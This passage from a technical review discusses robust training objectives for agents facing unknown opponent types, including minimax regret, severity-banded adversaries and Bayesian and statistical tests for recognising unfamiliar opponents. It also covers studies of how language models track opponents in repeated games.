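Some regret is unavoidable. In an example from *ROTATE*, one teammate always fetches the first of two objects and another always fetches the second, and every policy has some regret with at least one of them. Training that concentrates on the highest regret may therefore spend a lot of time on opponents against whom little improvement is possible. Maximizing the worst-case payoff can similarly focus training on opponents against whom no policy can earn anything.

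The other weakness is that regret depends on which policies are available. Suppose a lawyer adds a fourth policy that baits exploiters into a breach and collects damages. It earns 12 from an exploiter and nothing from anyone else. The best response to an exploiter is now worth 12 instead of 3, so the highest regret becomes 22 for Trusting, 10 for Testing, 9 for Guarded and 10 for the new policy. The developers would switch from Testing to Guarded, although neither policy's payoffs have changed and they don't intend to use the new one. One can defend the switch by pointing out that Testing earns much less from an exploiter than the new policy does, but the same is true of Guarded.

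Policies are found gradually during training. Aggarwal and How measure regret against the best policy found so far, so finding a better one can raise the regret of every earlier policy.

### Keeping rare types rare

Minimax regret gives a very rare type as much influence as a common one. Aggarwal and How illustrate this with a small game in which the three types have nominal shares of 25%, 70% and 5%. Minimax regret puts 39% probability on an action that suits only the 5% type and does very badly against the other two.

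Their alternative, probabilistically robust minimax regret, uses the nominal distribution only to decide which types are rare. The designer chooses a threshold $\delta$. Any group of types whose nominal shares add up to $\delta$ or less must stay at $\delta$ or less in total, and probability can otherwise move freely. If $S(p,\delta)$ is the set of mixes that obey this rule, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{q\in S(p,\delta)}\ \sum_\theta q(\theta)\,R(\pi,\theta).$$

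The regret bound carries over to every mix in the set, with this smaller quantity in place of the highest regret.

For example, suppose five types have nominal shares of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.12, and the threshold is 0.12. The fourth and fifth types are rare, so each can have a share of at most 0.12. Their combined nominal share of 0.15 is above the threshold, so no joint limit applies and together they can reach 0.24. The other three types have no limit, so the whole population could consist of the third type, which is far outside any reasonable set of nearby mixes.

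Raising the threshold from 0.12 to 0.15 makes the third type rare and cuts its largest possible share from 100% to 15%. A small error in a type's estimated share can have the same effect. In a sample of 100 opponents, a share of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.036, so a type with that true share could easily be estimated at 0.11 and count as rare under the 0.12 threshold. Designers should check whether small changes in the threshold or the estimated share would change their choice of policy.

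In the bargaining example, the nominal share of exploiters is zero, so a threshold of 0.1 lets them reach 10% while cooperators and hagglers can take any shares of the rest. The best single fixed policy is again Testing. If the program can randomise, the best choice is to use Trusting and Testing half the time each. This has an expected regret of 1.6 in the worst allowed mix, compared with 2 for Testing alone. But the hidden population has 25% exploiters, above the 10% limit. There the half-and-half policy earns 4.75, below its supposed floor of $7.25-1.6=5.65$, and Testing alone earns 6.0.

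### A hidden flag with three possible locations

Aggarwal and How tested their objective on a simulated game of capture the flag. Three Blue agents try to capture a flag at the end of a left, right or middle corridor. Two Red agents defend the flag and know its location, which is Red's type. Blue gets 1 for a capture and −1 if time runs out, so a payoff difference of 0.2 equals 10 percentage points in the capture rate. The nominal shares were 10% left, 35% right and 55% middle. With a threshold of 0.15, the left corridor's share could be at most 15%.

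They trained Blue for four objectives: expected payoff, minimax regret, their new objective, and the worst-case payoff over the same set of allowed mixes. In the three cautious versions, software repeatedly recalculated the most difficult mix of locations, and Blue then trained against it in the ordinary way. Aggarwal and How ran this 24 times from different starting networks, against each of three fixed Red strategies. The table shows the new objective's highest expected regret minus that of each alternative, so negative numbers favour the new objective:

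| Compared with | First Red strategy | Second Red strategy | Third Red strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | −0.183 | −0.146 | −0.155 |
| Minimax regret | −0.628 | −0.039 (unclear) | −0.059 |
| Worst-case payoff, same mixes | +0.013 (unclear) | +0.033 (unclear) | +0.005 (unclear) |

("Unclear" means that the 95% interval includes zero.)

The new objective's advantage over expected payoff is the most consistent result. In the worst allowed mix, Blue's payoff was also 0.16 to 0.21 higher, or 8 to 11 percentage points in captures. Blue's average payoff over the allowed mixes was practically the same. However, the new objective had lower regret in only 17, 14 and 13 of the 24 runs, which suggests that much of the average gain comes from runs where ordinary training went badly.

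The large gap against minimax regret in the first column comes from a rare type dominating training. In one run that Aggarwal and How describe, minimax regret made Blue train against the left flag in 13 of 14 stages. Blue's highest expected regret over the allowed mixes ended at 1.15, compared with 0.33 under the new objective.

The new objective has no clear advantage in regret over training on the worst-case payoff across the same mixes, and its worst-case payoff against the second Red strategy was 0.048 lower. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the limit on rare types, whichever of the two objectives is used.

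Aggarwal and How then designed a second map to separate the two objectives. They moved the middle flag deeper into its corridor, where even a good attack often fails, and brought the right flag closer. A designer who cares about payoff should then prepare for the middle flag, and one who cares about regret should prepare for the right flag, since failing to capture it wastes an easy chance. On this map, against one Red strategy, the new objective had 0.065 less regret but a worst-case payoff 0.044 lower. Given how the objectives are defined, this trade-off is expected on such a map.

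Aggarwal and How ran only Blue's half of one round of the oracle loop, which would normally train both sides. Red's strategies were fixed, so the experiment did not test a defender who adjusts to Blue's training.

### Grouping attackers by the damage they do

It is harder to list everything an attacker might want than to list three flag locations. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) sort attackers by their effect instead of their goals. In their setting, a fault or an attacker takes over one member of a cooperating team, and the other members don't know which one or what the attacker is trying to do.

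They first train a team without attackers, as a reference. Let $V_{\max}$ be its normal score, $V(\pi_0,\rho)$ its score when attacker $\rho$ controls one member, and $V_{\min}$ its score under the most damaging attacker of that member. The severity of the attacker is

$$\eta(\rho)=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\pi_0,\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

which runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for the most possible. Kazari and Dán divide this range into four equal bands. The bargaining program could do the same with Trusting as the reference. It earns 10 from a cooperator and −10 from an exploiter, so a counterparty from whom it earns −2 has a severity of 0.6 and belongs in the third band, even if nobody can say what that counterparty wants.

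Their method, BATPAL, then trains one attacker for each band. The attacker learns to hurt the current team as much as it can, under the condition that its damage to the reference team stays within the band. Without this condition, all four attackers might drift towards the same worst case. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_z p(z)\,\min_{\rho\in\Pi_z}V(\pi,\rho),$$

where $\Pi_z$ is the set of attackers with a given victim and severity band, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that group. Training also includes games without an attacker. The objective therefore combines an expected payoff across groups with a worst case inside each group, and Kazari and Dán gave all the groups equal weight.

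The bands also limit regret. Against attackers in the mildest of four bands, the reference team loses at most a quarter of the range between $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$. A team trained for the worst attacker in that band can do at least as well, so its regret is at most a quarter of the range. For band $k$ of $K$, the limit is $k/K$ of the range. The proof assumes that the team sees the full state and knows which band its attacker belongs to, but BATPAL has to estimate the band during play.

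Kazari and Dán tested it in four games against three kinds of attacker that none of the methods had been trained against. One tries only to reduce the team's score, and the other two also try to look normal, to different degrees. The table shows averages over the three attackers. Scores are win rates in the two StarCraft games and rescaled rewards in the other two.

| Game | Ordinary training | Best of three earlier robust methods | BATPAL | Team trained for the specific attacker |
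|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, five agents | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Spreading out to cover targets, three agents | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| StarCraft, five agents | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, ten agents | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Excluding teams that knew their attacker, BATPAL had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and unfamiliar attacker. When there was no attacker, it scored at least as well as ordinary training in all four games.

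A further comparison suggests that the bands matter, as well as the number of attackers. When Kazari and Dán replaced the attackers with four fixed ones trained to differ in severity and detectability, the win rate in five-agent StarCraft fell from 0.72 to 0.42 against one unfamiliar attacker and from 0.52 to 0.14 against another. The losses were much smaller in the spreading game. The unfamiliar attackers are fairly similar to the training ones, because all of them learned by reinforcement learning and control a single team member.

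### Battleship and the limits of a smaller gap

Changing the training mix can help even without a formal objective. In *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, Ahuja (2026) trained agents to play Battleship, in which a player fires at a grid to sink hidden ships. The ship layout, which corresponds to the type, stays fixed during a game, and the agent learns about it only from hits and misses. The nominal distribution placed the ships at random, and the test distribution spread them out.

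The first agent trained only on random layouts, the second on a fixed mixture of random and shifted layouts, and the third alternated between random layouts and the spread-out ones from the test. Each had the same amount of training, and Ahuja averaged the results over three runs. The numbers are shots needed to win, so lower is better:

| Player | Random layouts | Spread-out layouts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
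| Trained on random layouts | 90.0 | 100.3 | 10.3 |
| Trained on a fixed mixture | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
| Trained on alternating layouts | 93.3 | 84.4 | −8.9 |
| Firing at random | 96.0 | 95.5 | −0.5 |
| Script that targets the likeliest square | 44.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |

The mixture cut the gap from 10.3 to 3.1 shots, but the agent needed 1.3 more shots on random layouts. On spread-out layouts, it improved only from worse than random firing to about as good. The script has a larger gap but needs about half as many shots, so here too the gap is a poor indicator of which player is better.

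There are two more reasons for caution. The 100.3 is inconsistent with Ahuja's average of 100.0 for the worst tenth of those games, because an overall average can't exceed the average of its worst part. The error may be small, but it affects the size of the gap. Ahuja also doesn't say which shifted layouts the mixture contained, so the spread-out ones may not have been new to the second agent.

In another experiment, a learning opponent chose the layouts, as the worst-case objectives require. In four of nine rounds, its layouts were easier for the agent than random ones, which Ahuja attributes to the opponent's small training budget. A worst-case objective gives no protection against a worst case that training fails to find.

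Ahuja also proves that developers who estimate a type distribution need the shares of combinations of traits, not just the share of each trait. For example, suppose half of all counterparties are friendly and half are honest. A program that trusts friendly counterparties always succeeds if the friendly ones are the honest ones and always fails if they are the dishonest ones, even though the share of each trait is the same in both cases.

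### Learning the shares instead

Developers who can observe opponents' types after the fact may be able to learn the type distribution, which makes caution less necessary over time. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026) studies players who meet repeatedly, start with different beliefs about the distribution, and update them after each round. It separates the risk from not knowing the next opponent's type, which would remain even if a player knew the exact share of each type, from the risk from not knowing those shares. Uncertainty about the shares shrinks as observations accumulate, and the players' strategies approach those they would use if they knew the true distribution.

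The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone's type becomes public after each round, that the distribution belongs to a known family, and that players ignore the effect of their actions on later rounds. The bargaining program would rarely have such good information. If it used Guarded, it would never trust any counterparty, so it would never find out which ones would have abused that trust. Testing loses a little to each exploiter, but its records let the developers estimate how many exploiters there are.

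### Types that are not on the list

The guarantees of all the robust objectives cover only the types that the designer has listed, as does the floor under the worst mix of known partners. If developers left out exploiters, Trusting and Testing would have the same maximum regret of 2 over cooperators and hagglers, so the developers might as well choose Trusting. The bound would then imply a payoff of at least $7.25-2=5.25$ in the hidden population, but the program would earn only 3.5. Probabilistically robust minimax regret can limit the share of a rare type only if that type has a column in the table.

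Severity bands come closer to a complete list, because every attacker who controls one team member falls into one of them. But BATPAL trains against only one attacker per band, which may not be the worst one, and its bands don't cover two attackers working together.

Guarded's payoff of 3 doesn't depend on who the counterparty is, because Guarded accepts only deals that require no trust. If the developers have judged those deals correctly, the program will earn 3 even from a type that nobody has imagined.

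## Recognising an unfamiliar opponent during play

Guarded earns 3 from any counterparty, which is 5 less than Testing earns from a cooperator. A program could keep Guarded as its fallback and trust only counterparties it recognises. It would then have to judge from a limited number of moves whether a counterparty matches any type its developers prepared for.

### Updating a belief after each move

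The usual method keeps a probability for every type on a list. Albrecht and colleagues study a general version called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination:

1. The developers list some types, each of which gives a probability to every possible move.
2. They give each type a prior, its probability before play begins.
3. After each move by the opponent, the program multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that move. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
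4. For each of its own possible actions, the program predicts how every type would reply over the next few moves. It averages the payoffs using the current probabilities and takes the action with the highest average.

If $P(\theta)$ is the prior and $\pi_\theta(a_\tau\mid H_\tau)$ is the probability that type $\theta$ gave to the move $a_\tau$ after the history $H_\tau$, the belief at time $t$ is

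$$\Pr(\theta\mid H_t)=\frac{P(\theta)\prod_{\tau<t}\pi_\theta(a_\tau\mid H_\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\prod_{\tau<t}\pi_{\theta'}(a_\tau\mid H_\tau)}.$$

Suppose a program deals with the same counterparty many times. When it trusts, it gains 2 if the counterparty cooperates and loses 3 if the counterparty defects. When it doesn't trust, it gets nothing. The program therefore expects to gain from trusting when the chance of cooperation is above 60%. Its list has two types, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 50% of the time, with equal priors. If the counterparty cooperates in the first round, the probability of the 90% type rises to 64%. If it then defects, that probability falls to 26% and the predicted chance of cooperation is 61%, so the program still trusts. A second defection lowers the prediction to 53%, and the program stops trusting.

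Step 4 accounts for how the program's beliefs will change, so the program can choose a slightly worse action now because the reply will reveal the opponent's type.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the method's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate if the opponent's type is fixed, is on the list and has a positive prior. In experiments with ten candidate types, one of them correct, the program often identified the right one after three to five rounds. The prior still affected payoffs long afterwards because it changed the program's opening moves, which in turn changed how the opponent played.

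A program can sometimes predict an opponent correctly without identifying its type. In one example, two types cooperate as long as the program does. Once the program defects, one type starts defecting permanently with probability 0.1 in each round, and the other with probability 0.5. A program that always cooperates will predict both perfectly and never learn which one it has met.

The method breaks down if the opponent's type can change from round to round. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and chance picks between them each round. Once both moves have occurred, each type has given probability zero to a move that was played, so the formula divides zero by zero. Adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them solves this case but causes errors in others. If the opponent always plays A, and the list contains that type and one that chooses randomly between A and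 B, the probabilities would settle at two-thirds for the correct type and one-third for the random one, however long the game lasted.

### Why the belief can't show that the list is wrong

Now let the counterparty cooperate in 70 of 100 rounds. With equal priors, the odds in favour of the 50% type are

$$\frac{0.5^{100}}{0.9^{70}\times0.1^{30}}\approx1{,}260,$$

so the program gives it a probability of 99.9%. But a player who cooperates half the time would do so about 50 times in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 5. The observed count is

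$$z=\frac{70-50}{5}=4$$

standard deviations away, which happens by chance about once in 16,000 tries. A simple test rejects the type that the program is almost certain about. The 90% type fits even worse, since 70 is 6.7 standard deviations below its expected count.

The reason is that the formula divides by the probability that the list as a whole gave to the history. A very low value suggests that something is missing from the list, but the division discards that information and leaves only a comparison among the listed types. Albrecht and colleagues say that the beliefs measure relative likelihood and are "no measure of truth".

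More evidence makes the problem worse. After 200 rounds with 140 cooperations, the odds in favour of the 50% type are about 1.6 million to 1. With this list, the program will become nearly certain of the 50% type against anyone who cooperates less than about 73% of the time, and of the 90% type against anyone above that. The error matters in this case because the program does not trust a counterparty when trusting it would earn an average of 0.5 per round.

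Some recent agents built on language models also work from a fixed list. The prompt in *EpiAgent* (2026) has the model label its opponent as balanced, aggressive, conservative or a "calling station" (poker slang for a player who calls too often), with high, medium or low confidence. Low confidence could mean that two labels fit equally well or that none fits, and the right response may differ. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the model samples one strategy from a list of allowed labels. The prompt in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) instead has the model write its own hypotheses about a rock-paper-scissors opponent and revise them during play. The model can then consider types that no developer thought of, but the program still needs a way to check whether the current hypothesis fits.

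A partial remedy is to add a catch-all type to the list. Suppose the third type cooperates at some constant rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability it gives to a particular sequence of 70 cooperations and 30 defections is

$$\int_0^1 x^{70}(1-x)^{30}\,dx=\frac{70!\,30!}{101!},$$

about 427 times the probability under the 50% type. The program would then predict cooperation about 70% of the time and start to trust. However, this type covers only opponents whose rate is constant.

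### When a wrong list does no harm

A wrong list of opponent types matters only if it leads to the wrong actions. If trusting the opponent in the example had been worthwhile only at rates above 80%, the program would have been right not to trust it, whether the true rate was 50% or 70%.

Albrecht and colleagues work out conditions for this when the program gets a payoff of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. They compare the program with an ideal one that always knows the opponent's true type. In one example, the task is to choose the same action as an opponent who alternates between left and right. One listed type always plays right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the program completes the task by then. If the list contained only a type that alternates in the opposite order, the program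 would choose the wrong side every time and never complete the task.

They call a list like the last one critical. It can trap the program in a set of situations where the program expects its actions to work, but only different actions would. Given a list that isn't critical, the guarantees depend on how closely the program's choices match the ideal program's:

| Guarantee | Further condition |
|---|---|
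| If the ideal program has some chance of finishing, so does the real one | Every action the real program chooses could in fact lead to completion |
| If the ideal program always finishes, so does the real one | The real program moves only to states that the ideal one might also have moved to |
| Both have the same chance of finishing eventually | The real program chooses only actions that the ideal one might have chosen, and neither prefers to finish sooner |
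| Both have the same chance of finishing within any given time | The two move between matching groups of states with the same probabilities |

The final condition, called a probabilistic bisimulation, rules out critical lists by itself. Existing software can check it, but the check needs the opponent's true type. Developers can therefore run it against held-out opponents before release, but the program can't run it during play. The guarantees also apply only to finishing a task, not to the price a bargaining program gets. To avoid critical lists, Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a type that learns the opponent's behaviour from its moves. The catch-all type is a simple version of this.

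### Testing one type at a time

During play, the program can test a type against the opponent's moves without comparing it to other types. This is harder than using a classifier to compare simulated and real customers before release, because the program has only one opponent, and each of the opponent's moves may depend on everything before it. The program can rule out a type immediately if that type gave probability zero to a move that occurred. Otherwise, it has to decide how surprising the moves must be under that type before rejecting it.

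Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, propose a test that begins with score functions, which measure how well the observed moves fit the type's predictions. Write $\pi_\tau(a)$ for the probability that the type gave to action $a$ in round $\tau$, and $a_\tau$ for the action the opponent took. The three scores after $t$ rounds are

$$z_1=\frac1t\sum_\tau\frac{\pi_\tau(a_\tau)}{\max_a\pi_\tau(a)},$$

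$$z_2=\frac1t\sum_\tau\Bigl(1-\sum_a\pi_\tau(a)\,\bigl|\pi_\tau(a_\tau)-\pi_\tau(a)\bigr|\Bigr),$$

$$z_3=\sum_a\min\Bigl[\text{observed frequency of }a,\ \frac1t\sum_\tau\pi_\tau(a)\Bigr].$$

Three scores can measure how well a hypothesised type fits an opponent's actions. The first is high when the opponent takes the actions to which the type gives the highest probability. The second compares the probability of the opponent's action with the probabilities of actions drawn from the type. The third measures the overlap between the observed action frequencies and those the type predicts.

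No single score detects every wrong type. Under the 50% type, cooperation and defection are equally likely, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are exactly 1 whatever the opponent does. Only $z_3$ is affected by the 70 cooperations. It falls to $0.5+0.3=0.8$, while a genuine 50% type would average about 0.96.

The program then needs to know how low a score could fall by chance. It samples a sequence of moves $\hat a$ from the type and compares it with the opponent's real moves $a$ after every round so far:

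$$T(a,\hat a)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_k w_k\bigl[z_k(a^\tau)-z_k(\hat a^\tau)\bigr],$$

where $a^\tau$ means the first $\tau$ moves and the weights $w_k$ are equal. If the type is right, $a$ and $\hat a$ come from the same source, and $T$ should be about as far from zero as it would be for any other sequence from the type.

To find out how far that is, the program samples $N$ more sequences from the type, calculates $T$ for each against the same $\hat a$, and fits a curve to the results. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the fluctuations of $T$ eventually follow a normal distribution, but early in play they can be lopsided. They therefore fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter $\beta$ for the lean:

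$$f(x)=\frac{2}{\omega}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-\xi}{\omega}\right)\Phi\!\left(\beta\,\frac{x-\xi}{\omega}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and $\xi$ and $\omega$ set the curve's position and width. The p-value is approximately the height of the curve at the observed $T$ divided by its highest point, and the test rejects the type if this is below 0.01. This rule rejects a correct type less often than the usual p-value test at the same threshold. For a normal curve, it does so only 0.24% of the time, because the height falls to 1% of its peak about 3.03 standard deviations from the centre.

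Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on opponents that followed a random sequence of probabilities and ignored the other player's actions. They simulated 1,000 encounters of 10,000 rounds, half with the correct type and half with a wrong one, and repeated this for 2, 10 and 20 actions. Accuracy, the share of rounds with the right verdict, was often close to 100%. But $z_3$ used alone did very badly with wrong types, because the long-run frequencies of all these opponents converge to the same values. The only score that works against the 50% type is therefore the worst one against these opponents, which is a good reason to use several scores. Fifty sampled sequences were enough, and each round took less than 10 milliseconds.

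That accuracy figure is a poor measure of how quickly the test rejects a wrong type. A test that needed 500 rounds to do so would still be right in 95% of 10,000 rounds, but few negotiations last 500 rounds.

For opponents that react to the other player, the test reliably accepted correct types but also accepted many wrong ones, because it checks only the situations that the program's own moves produce. If a counterparty honours small promises and breaks large ones, a program that offers only small deals cannot distinguish it from one that honours every promise. Accuracy improved when the testing player chose its moves at random and so reached more situations, but it remained fairly low for opponents controlled by neural networks.

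*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate how many steps ahead the opponent reasons and pick a prepared policy to match. The classifier's choices affect the evidence it sees next and lead to histories unlike those in its training data, so the researchers also retrain it on games in which it chose the policies.

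### Opponents whose moves depend on earlier ones

A count of cooperations ignores their order. An opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting cooperates exactly 50 times in 100 rounds, so it passes a frequency test for the 50% type even though its next move is predictable.

Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, combines two tests to catch this. A chi-squared test compares the frequency of each action with the expected frequency. A runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same action and compares the number with what independent choices would produce. If action $j$ occurs $n_j$ times in $n$ rounds, the expected number of runs is

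$$\frac{n(n+1)-\sum_j n_j^2}{n}.$$

A random ordering of 50 cooperations and 50 defections has an expected 51 runs (unbroken stretches of the same move), with a standard deviation of about 5. An opponent that alternates between the two moves produces 100 runs. Each of the two tests uses a 2.5% threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

Ganzfried tested whether 500 people, who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer, chose at random with equal probabilities. A combined frequency and runs test rejected this hypothesis for 195 of them. Of these, 168 failed only the runs test, 17 failed only the frequency test and 10 failed both, so checking frequencies alone would have missed most of them.

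Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 were playing at random, but 50 rounds are too few to show that. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each would fail the frequency test only about 8% of the time, yet an opponent who always played paper would win an average of 0.1 points per round.

The runs test also misses opponents who react to the program's moves rather than their own. Suppose the program cooperates at random 70% of the time and the opponent copies the program's previous move. The copied moves are random too, so they look like those of an independent player who cooperates 70% of the time. If the program sorts the rounds by its own previous move, it will find that the opponent always cooperated after the program cooperated and never after it defected.

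### Testing after every round

A negotiating program benefits from detecting an unfamiliar opponent early, so it will test often. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the program ran 100 tests at the 1% level, each on fresh data, it would reject a correct type at least once 63% of the time. Tests after successive rounds share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but repeatedly testing a simple count at the 1% level will still reject any correct type if play goes on long enough. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use the same 1% threshold after every round, without adjusting for the number of tests.

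The catch-all type offers a way round this. The program tracks how many times more likely the observed moves are under the catch-all than under the type it is testing. If that type is correct, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1, like the money of a gambler who plays a fair game and can't go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 into 100. The program can therefore check the ratio after every round and reject the type if it reaches 100, with the same limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole encounter. In the example, the ratio after 100 rounds is 427.

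The drawback is that detection takes longer. If the counterparty cooperates steadily in 70% of rounds, the ratio reaches 100 after a little over 80 rounds, whereas a single z-test at the 1% level, planned in advance, could reject after 42.

The delay in detecting a difference grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. A single planned test with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss needs about 140 rounds to tell a cooperation rate of 70% from 50%, and about 2,400 to tell 55% from 50%. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) proves more generally that, with enough samples, one test can hold both kinds of error below a chosen level. That test accepts beliefs that are off by less than a set tolerance, which developers can choose based on the payoffs. If trusting is the better choice only when the opponent cooperates more than 60% of the time, mistaking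 55% for 50% doesn't change what the program should do, so it needn't spend 2,400 rounds telling them apart.

### Opponents who imitate a known type

A counterparty can behave exactly like a cooperator until a deal is large enough to be worth breaking, and no test can identify it before then. If the program's list of opponent types includes such an imitator, honest deals leave the relative odds of imitator and cooperator at their prior value. If the list omits the imitator, every honest deal makes the program more confident that it is dealing with a cooperator.

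That confidence slows the program's reaction. Suppose a counterparty cooperates in 90 of the first 100 rounds and defects in every round after that. At round 100, the odds in favour of the 90% type over the 50% type are nearly 10 quadrillion to 1, and each defection divides them by only 5. The program keeps trusting through 24 defections in a row and loses 72. Someone who looked only at the latest rounds would have noticed much earlier, since a 90% type has a 1 in 100,000 chance of defecting five times in a row.

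The statistic $T$ also reacts slowly, because it averages scores that are themselves averages over the whole history. If an opponent departs from the type after round 100, by round 150 the averaged values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ have moved by only about 6% of the change in each round's score.

Giving more weight to recent rounds helps when an opponent changes its behaviour. The prompt in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* instructs the model to prioritise the most recent consistent behaviour if the opponent seems to have changed. But the shorter the memory, the more often chance defections are mistaken for a change. If an opponent consistently cooperates with 90% probability, a program that flagged a change after two defections in a row would do so wrongly about once every 110 rounds, while one that waited for five would do so about once every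 111,000.

An opponent that knows the test can also stay just inside its limits. If a counterparty defects 15% of the time instead of 10%, a trusting program loses an extra 0.25 per round, and a planned test with 1% error rates needs about 1,000 rounds to detect the difference. The opponent can instead defect once, on the largest deal. One defection is normal for a type that cooperates 90% of the time, and these tests count moves but ignore how much money was at stake. A recognition test therefore needs a limit on how much the program can lose before the test reacts.

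### Noticing, believing and acting in language models

Language models usually receive the history as text and choose a move without an explicit list or formula. When a model plays badly, it may have missed the opponent's pattern, or found it and failed to act on it. Several 2026 studies try to distinguish these two failures.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed opponents, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each. The model saw only the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured the probabilities it gave to the five possible opponents and to its two possible moves. The table shows the results before and after the reasoning, in percent:

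| Opponent | Named correctly, before | Named correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.7 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 83.3 |
| Always defects | 90.6 | 96.0 | 34.2 | 93.6 |
| Plays at random | 0.0 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 86.8 |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | 9.7 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 87.9 |
| Copies the model's last move | 49.3 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

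The model rarely recognised the random player but still chose well, because defection is the best reply both to a random player and to most of the types it might be mistaken for. It also identified the unforgiving opponent no more often than random guessing among five options would. The 87.9% in that row is less impressive than it looks because the model mostly defected, and defection is the best move against this opponent only after an earlier defection has ended cooperation for good.

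Reasoning hurt the model against the copying opponent. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final identification was wrong, the model had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning. Part of the problem is that after ten rounds of mutual defection, an opponent that copies has the same record as one that always defects.

A deliberate probe would distinguish an opponent that always defects from one that copies the model's moves. Under the prompt's payoffs and 70% chance of another round, cooperating twice loses an expected 1.7 points if the opponent always defects. If the opponent copies, cooperating from then on gains about 3.7 points. The probe is worthwhile if the model's estimated probability of a copying opponent is above roughly 32%.

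Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for information that models hold but don't use. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to read facts such as the opponent's strategy from the internal activations of three open-weight models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. In repeated games with two actions, the best response to the probe's estimate earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement from random to optimal play.

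This is strong evidence that the models played badly, but weaker evidence about their hidden beliefs. The opponents chose each move with fixed probabilities, so counting their past moves gives a good estimate of their strategy. A classifier trained on the raw history estimated the strategy almost as well as the probe. A short script that counted the opponent's moves and chose the best reply would probably also have beaten the models. The models also preferred an action labelled "A" to one labelled "B", whatever the payoffs. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

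The same study found that updating got worse as the repeated games went on. By the tenth round, the correlation between changes in the models' internal estimates and the changes that Bayes' rule requires had fallen to less than half its starting value. In Llama, the opponent's first and last moves were easiest to read from the activations, and the middle ones were hardest. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end, though they didn't test such an opponent.

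A stronger model's weak point seems to be working out what the opponent is doing. The hide-and-seek study *Beyond Successful Play* used simulated opponents whose beliefs and move probabilities the researchers could calculate exactly. When they gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's rules, its predictions were within 0.001 of the correct probability in 52 of 54 decisions. When it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the history alone, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. In another test, replacing its estimates with the correct beliefs raised the share of decisions in which it chose the best action from 66.7% to 96.3%. Some of that gain might come from a shortcut, since a simple rule can turn the supplied belief into a move.

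Sobotka and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they put the probes' estimates into the prompt. This is compatible with the GPT-5.4 result, because their open-weight models had to answer immediately with a single letter, while GPT-5.4 could reason first and received exact beliefs instead of estimates.

A better result after adding a belief tracker doesn't prove that the agent uses it. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a running estimate of each player's role in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Over 200 matched pairs of games, the villagers' side won 39.0% with the estimates and 20.5% without. Yet the agents' actions matched the estimates' recommendations only about 21% of the time. The villagers' side also benefited more when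 only the werewolves had the estimates than when only the villagers' side had them. Gao and colleagues leave the cause of the improvement open.

These experiments mostly measure how well a model chooses among known possibilities. Tirapongprasert and colleagues, for example, offered the model only the five types in use when they asked about its opponent. To measure recognition of an unfamiliar opponent, developers could add an opponent that fits none of the labels, allow the answer "none of these", and count how often the model gives that answer correctly for the new opponent and wrongly for the familiar ones.

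## Adapting to an opponent without becoming exploitable

A program that recognises its opponent can play the best response and earn more than a worst-case policy would. But that response may do badly if the program has misidentified the opponent, or if the opponent notices and changes strategy. Developers can compromise between fully trusting the program's model of the opponent and using a cautious fallback by limiting how much the program may lose and looking for the policy that earns the most within that limit.

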